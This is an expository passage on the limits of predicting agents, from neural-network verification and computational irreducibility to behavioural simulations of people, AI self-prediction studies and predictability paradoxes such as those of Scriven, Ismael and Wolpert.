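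Transformers are harder to verify because of a step called softmax, which makes the weight given to each part of the input depend on all the other parts. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found a more exact way to calculate the ranges for this step and tested it on small transformers that read handwritten digits. For a model that only had to tell 0 from 1, the method raised the share of images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. For a model that had to distinguish all ten digits, with the same amount of change allowed to each pixel, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

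Better tools are unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifying a common type of network is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large group of problems with no known fast general method. In the worst case, the time existing tools need to reach a definite answer grows exponentially with the size of the network, and faster tools sometimes return an inconclusive result.

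Rounding causes another problem because many tools assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as valid on one computer and not on another, so the contest now checks every counterexample with the same version of the software.

Researchers have proved properties of only very small language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy for a tiny transformer whose only task was to pick the largest of several numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, and suggests formally verifying the ordinary software around an AI system instead. For example, a developer might prove that a sandbox never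 opens a network connection, even if they can prove nothing about the model inside it.

### Can one method predict every agent in time?

Most real agents have deadlines. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) considers agents that answer yes-or-no questions and counts silence after T steps as "no". This removes the halting problem, because a predictor can run the agent for T steps and see what it has answered. Lloyd then adapts a proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that no general method can predict all such agents in T steps or fewer.

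Imagine a table with a numbered row for every possible agent and a numbered column for every question. Its top corner might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Agent 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Suppose a program F could work out any entry within the time limit. A programmer could then build an agent G that uses F to find agent 1's answer to question 1, agent 2's answer to question 2 and so on down the diagonal, and gives the opposite answer each time. In this table, G would answer no, yes, no. Reversing an answer takes practically no time, so G also meets the time limit and must have its own row, with some number g. But on question g, G must give the opposite of agent g's answer, and agent g is G. This is impossible, so F must sometimes need more than T steps.

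Lloyd concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much work as making it. The proof shows only that every general method of prediction is too slow for some agents. Someone who always orders the fish is easy to predict, even if they study the menu for half an hour first. The proof relies on an agent, G, that contains a copy of the predictor, and it sets no minimum time for predicting a given agent that doesn't.

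The proof is also about the number of steps a prediction takes, not the time. A predictor whose computer is a thousand times faster than the agent can take a hundred times as many steps and still finish well before the agent does. Lloyd himself imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and announces their decision before they make it.

An agent trying to predict its own decision can only go through its decision process, because it has no faster computer to run that process on. By the time it has a prediction, it has already made the decision. Lloyd thinks this is why people feel that their choices are free even if physical laws determine them.

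### Computational irreducibility

Some processes can be predicted by a shortcut. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on each day before then. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many other processes have no such shortcut, and that predicting them takes as much work as carrying out every step, or nearly as much. He called this computational irreducibility and suspected that it explains why human will seems free.

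Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one before. Some of these rules have shortcuts. Suppose a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours in the previous row was black. Starting from a single black cell, this rule draws Pascal's triangle, with black cells for the odd numbers, and a simple test gives the colour of any cell in the millionth row without working out the earlier rows. Other rules that are just as short produce patterns that look random, and Wolfram thought these had to be run row by row.

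Wolfram gave no exact definition of irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye, in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), show that the fastest possible time for computing a result depends on the type of machine. This complicates the natural definition, that a process is irreducible if no machine can compute its result faster. For example, a Turing machine with one tape needs a number of steps proportional to the square of a text's length to check whether the text reads the same backwards. With two tapes, the number is proportional to the length. For a text of a thousand letters, that is roughly a million steps with one tape and a thousand with two.

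*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) defines irreducibility by the route a computation takes as well as its time. In words, a function f is irreducible if nobody can compute f(n) without following approximately the same path as someone who computes f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). For a cellular automaton, f(n) would be the nth row. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) adds a theorem that no Turing machine can compute an irreducible function faster than an efficient machine that goes through all the earlier values.

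Proving that any interesting process meets the definition is much harder. *Explaining Emergence* identifies only candidates, and Krumm and Müller (2021) say in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that it is unclear how many functions qualify. Nobody has shown that brains or AI models do. Even if they did, a predictor might find a shortcut to answering a less detailed question. For example, it may be easy to predict that a colleague will refuse to work on Christmas Day, even if predicting every word of their reply requires simulating them.

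### Does predicting a person mean recreating them?

Krumm and Müller ask what a successful prediction has to contain. They imagine a cook named John, who sometimes remembers his late wife in the morning and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan John and his flat overnight and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which works out what he will have for breakfast. Does the computer have to reproduce John's memory of his wife to get the answer right?

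They conjecture that a universal Turing machine, which can reproduce the output of any other machine, must simulate most machines step by step to do so. They call this computational sourcehood, because the process being predicted would then be the source of its outputs even inside the predictor. Unlike irreducibility, the claim applies to predictions however long they take.

Textbook universal machines work step by step, but Krumm and Müller could not prove that every universal machine must, or find a satisfactory way to state the conjecture. Their first idea was to require that some simple procedure can read the original's steps from the predictor's memory. But a predictor could carry out those steps with almost all its memory encrypted, and no simple procedure would find them. If the rules allow more complicated procedures, the procedure can do the whole simulation itself, and even a machine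 that only counts the passing seconds would qualify as a predictor. Their latest version requires similar states of the original to match similar states of the predictor, but they have no precise definition of "similar".

Krumm and Müller were interested in free will, but their conjecture would also matter for the moral standing of simulated people. If it holds for human beings, an exact prediction of how John would take the news of another death would normally contain a copy of the process that makes him grieve. The conjecture doesn't settle whether the copy would feel anything. Some philosophers believe the right process is enough for feeling, whatever it runs on, while others think a living body is necessary. If the first view is correct, running the simulation a thousand times to compare ways of breaking the news would cause a thousand episodes of grief.

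If the conjecture is false, a predictor might get the same answers from a process that contains nothing like John's feelings. Approximate models may avoid the problem in any case, because the conjecture concerns exact predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions without reproducing what happens in their brain. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, though, it would probably make something up.

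### How fast physics lets a computer run

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates the greatest speed that physics could allow. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. A computer with a mass of one kilogram has a total energy of E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of

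2E/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Dividing the energy among many processors would not raise the total computing speed, because each would run more slowly. Lloyd warns that engineers may never get near the limit. Nearly all of an ordinary laptop's energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and it uses billions of electrons to store one bit.

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain depend mostly on how much biological detail matters. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for most levels of detail, and about 10⁴³ if the emulation had to include the random behaviour of single molecules. The table shows four of the lower levels. The last column is the time a perfectly efficient computer performing 10²¹ operations per second would take to simulate ten minutes of brain activity.

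| Detail | Operations per second of brain activity | Time for ten minutes of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Individual neurons that fire or stay silent | 10¹⁸ | 0.6 seconds |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 100 minutes |
| Distribution of protein complexes in cells | 10³⁰ | About 19,000 years |

Even the estimate for single molecules is more than ten million times below Lloyd's limit for one kilogram, so quantum mechanics does not prevent a computer from running faster than a brain. Heat is a more serious obstacle. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, explains that a computer at room temperature must produce at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for every bit it discards. Ordinary computers produce around a hundred million times as much. If each operation discards one bit, simulating a brain on such a computer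 would take about 300 watts at the lowest estimate, and more power than the Earth receives from sunlight at the highest estimate in the table. Even with the minimum possible heat, the highest estimate would require three gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors.

Heat also limits how much a predictor gains from a bigger computer, because the heat has to escape through the computer's surface. A ball-shaped computer with twice the radius has eight times the volume but can sustain only four times the speed. Earley calculates that reversible computers, which discard almost no information, could sustain about 5.7 times the speed, but conventional chips are not reversible.

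A predictor also has to allow for overhead, the extra work involved in running the copy, and for the time it takes to set up. If the agent takes T seconds to decide and its own process amounts to r operations per second, the prediction will be ready after

s + krT/C seconds,

where s is the set-up time, k is the overhead factor and C is the computer's speed. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to choose between two job offers and that a model of individual neurons is detailed enough. The computer performs 10²¹ operations per second, ten times as much work is needed as in the ideal case, and it takes five minutes to load the scan of the person's brain. The prediction is ready after 300 + 6 = 306 seconds, nearly five minutes before the decision. For a choice that takes two seconds, the same computer would be almost five minutes late. And if the model had to include the electrical activity within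 each neuron, the prediction about the job would take nearly 17 hours.

An overhead factor of ten may be optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware problems for mammal-sized brains are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, not raw processing power. A processor that spends most of its time waiting for data runs far below its advertised speed. An insect-sized nervous system, however, fits on a single graphics chip.

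A copy of an AI agent often runs on the same kind of chip as the original, so a predictor cannot count on the copy being much faster. Extra chips may not help much with a single answer, because a language model normally produces each token only after the one before, but they do let the predictor run many copies at once on different inputs. A copy can also get ahead by skipping the original's waiting time. If an AI assistant emails a supplier and waits a day for the reply, a predictor can give the copy an invented reply straight away and see what it does next, but the forecast then depends on how closely the invented reply matches the real one.

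## Predicting with an approximate model when there is no copy

Most predictors have no copy of the agent, only a record of what it has done. A shop has its customers' past orders, for example, and a football coach has videos of the next opponent. An approximate model built from such a record can work well while conditions stay the same, but when they change, the right prediction may depend on something the record does not contain.

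### Fitting a model to a record

A record lists situations and what the agent did in each. To build a model from this record, the predictor chooses a general form, such as a set of rules or a neural network, and adjusts it until its outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible. More data makes the model more accurate in familiar situations. After 400 similar cases, a predictor can usually estimate how often the agent does something to within about five percentage points.

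Behaviour in new situations is harder to predict because different models can fit the same record. Suppose Anna cycles to work all summer and takes the bus all winter. She may dislike the cold, or she may dislike cycling home in the dark. Both explanations fit every day so far, and ten more years of the same routine would not distinguish them. But if her employer moves her to a shift that ends at noon, the first explanation predicts that she will still take the bus in January, and the second predicts that she will cycle.

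### What a record can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much a record can reveal about an agent's choices after a change in its environment. Their assumptions are generous to the predictor:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, with variables, rules for how they affect each other, and hidden factors that occur with certain probabilities.
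- It always chooses the option with the best expected outcome according to that model, and the predictor knows which outcomes it wants.
- It is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every option in the environment where the predictor has observed it.
- The record includes every option, so the predictor knows these probabilities too.

The agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the predictor can rule out at least one option because another option is better according to every causal model that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if the predictor can rule out all but one option in this way.

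The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is. The table shows which treatments work for each type now, and what two agents believe would work if every patient had normal blood pressure.

| Patient type | Normal blood pressure now? | What works now | Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's belief |
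|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |

At present, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so both agents prefer B. Now suppose all patients start taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. Agent 1 expects B to work for 80% of them and A for 20%, so it still prefers B. Agent 2 expects A to work for 80% and B for 40%, so it switches to A. The predictor could not have foreseen this difference from the record, because the agents agree about everything that has happened so far.

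The example also shows how gaps in the record limit prediction. The record establishes what an agent believes about the 40% of patients who already have normal blood pressure: B works for all of them and A for half. It contains nothing about how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure became normal. An agent might believe that A would work for all of them and B for none, which would give A a success rate of 80% and B 40%. Or it might believe the reverse, which would give B 100% and A 20%. B's advantage could therefore range from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the predictor cannot rule out the agent choosing either treatment.

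In general, suppose a change fixes some variable at the value z. The predictor can rule out option d* if and only if there is another option d for which

P(z and a good outcome, with d) + P(z and a bad outcome, with d*) > 1.

The predictor can read both probabilities from the record. In the example, they add up to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out A and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for ruling out B. If the options do not affect the variable, the sum can exceed 1 only when more than half of the recorded cases already had the value z. So a predictor may be able to say what an agent will do when a common value becomes universal, but not when a rare one does.

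The agent may also know something about the particular case, such as the patient's age. The condition then becomes

g/(q + m) − (g* + m*)/(q* + m*) > 0,

where g is the recorded probability of seeing this age, the value z and a good outcome together, q is the probability of seeing this age and z together, and m is the probability that the variable did not have the value z. Letters with a star refer to option d*, the others to option d.

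Records from several environments narrow the range of possible choices. But if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed and the predictor does not know how, the predictor cannot rule out any choice, however long the record is. Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, and find that if the agent's beliefs about the familiar environment may be wrong by up to ten percentage points, the lowest possible value of B's advantage falls from −40 to −55. If the agent's real goal might be unrelated to the outcome the predictor has been measuring, the predictor again cannot rule out any choice.

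These limits describe the worst case because they allow for every causal model that fits the record, including far-fetched ones. A pharmacologist might have good reason to think Agent 2's beliefs unlikely and could then give odds, but those odds would come from knowledge of medicine, not from the agent's past behaviour. The limits do not apply to someone who can run an exact copy of the agent in the new environment.

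### Predicting one choice or a whole sequence

Psychologists usually write a separate model for each kind of experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one model, Centaur, for all of them. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. In one typical task, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines.

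The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. On average (a geometric mean), it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also did better than both alternatives when the researchers changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they used a three-machine version of the slot-machine task.

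In these tests, Centaur saw all of the participant's real choices up to that point. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) instead let it make every choice itself. In one task, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds their payout rates swap. A model that repeats the person's last choice will be right in most rounds, because people seldom switch. Left to play alone, it will tend to stay with the same machine after the swap. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted single choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less to the swap when it played alone, and in some runs it never changed machines.

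The comparison data for that task came from a standard learning model, not from people. On another task, the team used human data and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' earlier report of human-like exploration on the same task. On a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur both at predicting single choices and at playing alone.

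Predicting an agent's behaviour over the next week requires a model that can run without new observations of the agent. Each prediction builds on earlier ones, so an error in Monday's prediction can spoil Friday's.

### Simulating particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

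They repeated the analysis in 2026 with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched a person's answers to the 150 main survey questions.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
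| Model given both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Basic facts about a person thus hardly helped the model predict their answers, but the interview helped a lot. Most of the transcript was unnecessary, since removing 80% of it lowered the score only to 67.1%. The researchers had removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but people still mentioned the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

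The simulations were worse at predicting choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information was wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices changed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Knowing what people said about themselves apparently did not help the model predict what they would do with money. The simulated players also behaved more like textbook profit-maximisers than the real ones did.

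Peng, Gui and colleagues got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Each digital twin was a language model that imitated one person, using that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins and their humans then took part in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The researchers scored each answer by how close it was to the human's, with 1 being a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 basic facts about the person, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

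The extra information did help the twins rank people. The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was 0.20, up from 0.15 with only the basic facts, although both are weak. A model can rank people better without getting closer to the right answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is wrong by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also wrong by one point each time, but it correctly identifies who feels less in control.

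The questions seem a more likely reason for the poor scores than the choice of language model, since Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.23. Park's team mostly asked about politics, religion, family and work, which people had also discussed in their interviews, while many of the new questions put to the twins had little to do with the information they were given. Three members of Park's team founded a company that sells simulations of people, though only after the team had collected its data.

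### Group averages

A model can predict a group's total accurately while misclassifying many of its members. Suppose 60% of voters support a new tram line. A predictor who labels a random 60% of them as supporters gets the total exactly right but, on average, classifies only 52% of individuals correctly. A predictor who labels every voter a supporter classifies 60% of individuals correctly but puts total support at 100%.

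Language models have done well at predicting which experiments will change a group's average answer. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. The correlation between the 476 predicted effects and the real ones was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. But a correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, and a model that made every effect five times too large could still have a correlation of 1. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues' best-informed simulation had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects, but its effects were typically 4.9 times too large.

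Simulated opinion polls have been less successful. The average answer of Peng's twins differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error you would expect from polling ten people. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that polls of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also found that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report).

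Simulated polls are more accurate on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, compared simulated polls with real ones. The simulation came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but was wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from a polling firm, which has an interest in the answer, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model had learned the familiar results from its training data.

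### AI models that predict each other and themselves

One AI model can also serve as an approximate model of another. Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models to predict the same features. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the models predicted their own answers better than the other models did. Binder's team concluded that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about its own workings that nobody could get from its behaviour.

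A simpler explanation is that models predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests this by comparing how well a model predicts itself with how well nearly identical models predict it. The researchers asked models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity would explain.

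Apparent self-knowledge can also come from clues available to anyone. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote a sentence and then judged their own temperature, or randomness setting. Other models judged it from the prompt and the sentence alone, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that they did just as well. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence usually rated its temperature as high, whatever the real setting.

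Other experiments support privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes one in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly selected weights for different considerations, much as a house buyer might care twice as much about the garden as the kitchen. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they were trained to use at 0.54 and 0.50, while the reports of models without this training barely correlated with them. But the trained models may simply have recalled facts about their preferences that the training taught them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) shows that a model's explanation of its own answer helps outside models predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, calls the evidence mixed.

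For prediction, it may not matter whether the advantage comes from introspection or similarity. Either way, a close relative of the target is a good choice of model, and the target itself may be better. But someone who can ask an AI model what it would do in a situation can usually put it in that situation and see what it does. Asking is most useful when the situation would be expensive or dangerous to set up.

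### How to judge an approximate model

A predictor should test a model on cases that played no part in building it, and these should differ from the record as future cases will. Park and colleagues also trained a model on other participants' answers to the survey, and it matched 75.2% of answers from people it had not seen. That is a fair test of predicting new people's answers to old questions, but it provides little evidence about new questions. Published experiments are a poor test for language models because the results may be in their training data. Peng's digital twins, for instance, strongly tended to accept the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one.

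The score also needs a simple baseline, such as giving everyone the most common answer, and a measure of how consistent the target is. In 2024, Park's team reported a relative accuracy of 85%, which was the simulation's accuracy divided by how often people repeated their own answers. On the 2026 figures, the most common answer alone would score 75% by this measure. A more informative score subtracts the baseline first:

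(accuracy − baseline) / (self-consistency − baseline)

The model with both the interview and the survey answers scores (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 67%. The model with only basic facts about each person scores 5%. In the economic games, the equivalent score is below zero because the best-informed model did slightly worse than the group average.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so self-consistency is not a strict upper limit on accuracy. If someone randomly answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" the other 10%, two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A predictor that always says "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

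## When the agent learns what was predicted

If an agent always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, every forecast it hears before acting will be wrong, even if the predictor has a perfect copy of the agent and unlimited computing power. A forecast kept secret from the agent can still be right, and a public forecast can be right if the agent reacts less sharply to it.

### The paradox of predictability

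Rummens and Cuypers describe the problem with a few short equations. At some fixed time the predictor has to write down a 0 or a 1. Later, the agent chooses 0 or 1. If P is the prediction and A is the action, the predictor's task is to make

P = A.

But the agent sees the prediction before it acts, and it is contrapredictive, which means that it does the opposite of whatever it learns someone has predicted:

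A = not-P.

The predictor therefore needs a P for which

P = not-P,

and neither 0 nor 1 will do.

An agent that does the opposite of what it is told it will do is easy to build. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. The box has no free will and nothing in it is random, so this kind of unpredictability is not evidence of either.

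This looks like a paradox because a predictor who knows everything about a deterministic system should be able to predict what it will do. Rummens and Cuypers answer that the outcome is still settled in advance. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. The agent will then choose 1, as anyone, including the predictor, can work out. But the predictor can't turn this knowledge into a correct prediction, because if it wrote 1 instead, the agent would choose 0.

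An observer outside the universe does not have this difficulty. The laws of nature fix both P and A, and the observer only has to find a third number, P*, that equals A. An embedded predictor's prediction is P itself, so it is right only if P equals A, and nothing guarantees that the laws make them equal.

A second person in the same room can predict the box as well as the outside observer by watching the predictor and keeping quiet. Even the predictor can truthfully say that the box will flash whichever colour the predictor doesn't name, though it can't correctly name that colour.

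### Can the agent work out the prediction for itself?

The philosopher Michael Scriven had published a different version in 1965, in which nobody announces the prediction. The agent, or "avoider", has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of the predicted action. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) explains why the predictor can't succeed by simply reversing its answer at the end. However many times the predictor changes its answer, the avoider copies the whole process, including the changes, and does the opposite of the final answer.

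"Scriven on Human Unpredictability", by Lewis and Richardson, objects to the amount of calculation that Scriven's argument requires. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, which includes the avoider's calculation, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation to know what to avoid. Scriven's argument needs both of them to finish. Suppose that, to finish, each must carry out more steps than the other. Then they can't both finish, however many steps each can manage. If the predictor can manage a million steps and the avoider only a thousand, only the predictor finishes, and the prediction is right. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess.

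Lewis and Richardson found no reason to accept the assumption that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations, which they call the Compatibility Premise. They thought people could easily accept it by accident because a similar statement is true. Against any given avoider, some predictor could do enough calculation, and against any given predictor, some avoider could. It does not follow that both could do enough against each other. Similarly, either of two people can name a number larger than any given number, but they can't both name the larger one.

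Scriven could instead have imagined an avoider with no deadline, who puts off choosing until the calculation is done. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either the predictor or the avoider finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must go on calculating forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept that anyone could do, even in principle.

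They did accept a weaker conclusion, that for every predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict. Scriven's argument does not establish his stronger claim, that there is a single avoider no predictor can predict.

### Does a faster predictor help?

Some philosophers thought that speed would also decide the version in which the agent sees the prediction, and that whoever calculated faster would win. They imagined the predictor announcing 0, working out that the agent would now choose 1, announcing 1 instead, working out that the agent would switch back to 0, and so on until the agent had to choose.

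Rummens and Cuypers reply that a real prediction has to be ready at some definite time before the act. The agent then has until the act to react, and it only has to reverse one answer. A faster computer would have an answer ready sooner, but the answer would still be 0 or 1. The predictor could succeed only by waiting until the agent no longer had time to respond. If Ismael's box takes a thousandth of a second to switch lights, the prediction would have to arrive less than a thousandth of a second before the flash.

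The announced version gives a stronger result than Scriven's because one simple box defeats every predictor that has to tell it the prediction before it acts, so there is no need to build a special avoider for each predictor. The result applies only to predictions that reach the box. If the predictor gives the box a false prediction and keeps the true one in a sealed envelope, the sealed one can be right every time.

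### Disagreement about the cause

Ismael gives two explanations of why the predictor fails. One is that nobody inside the universe can have all the information needed to calculate the future. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event here an hour from now can depend on anything within about a billion kilometres, including signals that have not arrived yet. However many facts a predictor collects, it can never be sure that it has them all.

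This is true, but it explains little about a box on a table, because signals from a billion kilometres away hardly ever affect which light comes on. Someone who knows the wiring and the input can reliably predict the light. Rummens and Cuypers also show that the predictor would fail even with complete information.

Ismael's other explanation is more convincing. Any way of working out the colour of the light from the known facts requires the prediction, so the predictor would have to know its prediction before making it. She compares this to asking a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no", which it cannot answer correctly with either "yes" or "no".

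The philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that the paradox is the halting problem in another form. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* explains that, on this view, the paradox depends only on whether the agent can carry out the same procedure as the predictor, not on whether anyone announces the prediction or whether the predictor is part of the universe. Even a mind outside the universe would fail if it used such a procedure. Rummens replied in 2024 that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents.

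Gijsbers's explanation fits Scriven's avoider well, because the avoider runs the predictor's procedure. Lewis and Richardson's objection then applies, since an agent that could run the procedure in principle may not finish before it has to choose. The explanation fits Ismael's box less well, because the predictor gives the box the result and the box calculates almost nothing.

The debate goes back to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict itself. In one argument, he used Gödel's theorem to describe a mathematical question about a computer's own information that the computer could never settle. He concluded that the computer could not predict whether it would answer. Rummens and Cuypers point out that an engineer could program the computer to print an error message when it received such a question, and the computer could easily predict that it would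 print the message.

In the 1960s, the brain scientist Donald MacKay imagined that the brain worked like clockwork and that a computer could predict its every state. If you learned of such a prediction, your brain would change, and the prediction might no longer describe it. Takács uses this idea to argue that nobody can predict their own decisions with certainty. But a change in your brain need not change your decision. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of a person who will help a neighbour mend a shed tomorrow. If this person hears the prediction and sees no good reason to stay at home, they will still go.

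### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit that applies to observation and memory as well as prediction. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts with the set U of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on these histories:

- X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including the program someone has given it and the question they have asked.
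- Y(u) is its conclusion in that history, which is either 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no".

Let Γ(u) be whatever the user wants to know, such as the colour of a certain traffic light at noon tomorrow. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is some setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for each colour, the device can be set up to guarantee a correct answer to the question "Will the light be this colour?" The definition does not restrict how the device works or how long it takes, and even allows the answer to come after the event.

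The proof that no device can infer everything takes only a few lines. Let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer it, the device must be able to answer the question "Is Y equal to −1?" It therefore needs a setup for which

Y(u) = 1 if and only if Y(u) = −1.

No history satisfies this, so no such setup exists. The same argument works for any device, so every device has at least one thing it cannot infer.

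Wolpert shows that such a question can also be about the future state of the world. In a deterministic universe, we can use the laws of physics to work out every state at one o'clock that could follow from the device displaying "yes" at noon. If we ask the device before noon whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside this set of states, the correct answer is "yes" exactly if the device displays "no" at noon, so the device cannot answer correctly. Giving it more time or typing the right answer into its program would not help. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) adds that the limits would apply even to agents with computers more powerful than any Turing machine and faster-than-light signals.

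Two devices also cannot infer each other if people can set them up independently. If they could, some setup of the first would guarantee Y₁ = Y₂, and some setup of the second would guarantee Y₂ = −Y₁. Someone could use both setups at once, and Y₁ would then have to equal −Y₁, which is impossible. So at most one of two independent forecasting machines can be infallible about the other's answers.

These theorems do not show that any event is unpredictable for everyone, or that a device will often be wrong. Wolpert proves that for any single function Γ there is a device that infers it. A device that failed only on questions tied to its own output could correctly predict the weather, every election and every move of a chess opponent without contradicting the theorems. Wolpert notes that the limits often do not matter in practice, because people want to predict particular things, not everything.

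### When a public forecast can be right

Economists have long known that forecasts can defeat themselves. Suppose an expert predicts a wheat surplus next year and a lower price. Farmers believe it and plant something else, so the price rises. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often find a forecast that remains right after they react. Herbert Simon applied the proof to election forecasts the same year. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) explains the proof and examines its assumptions.

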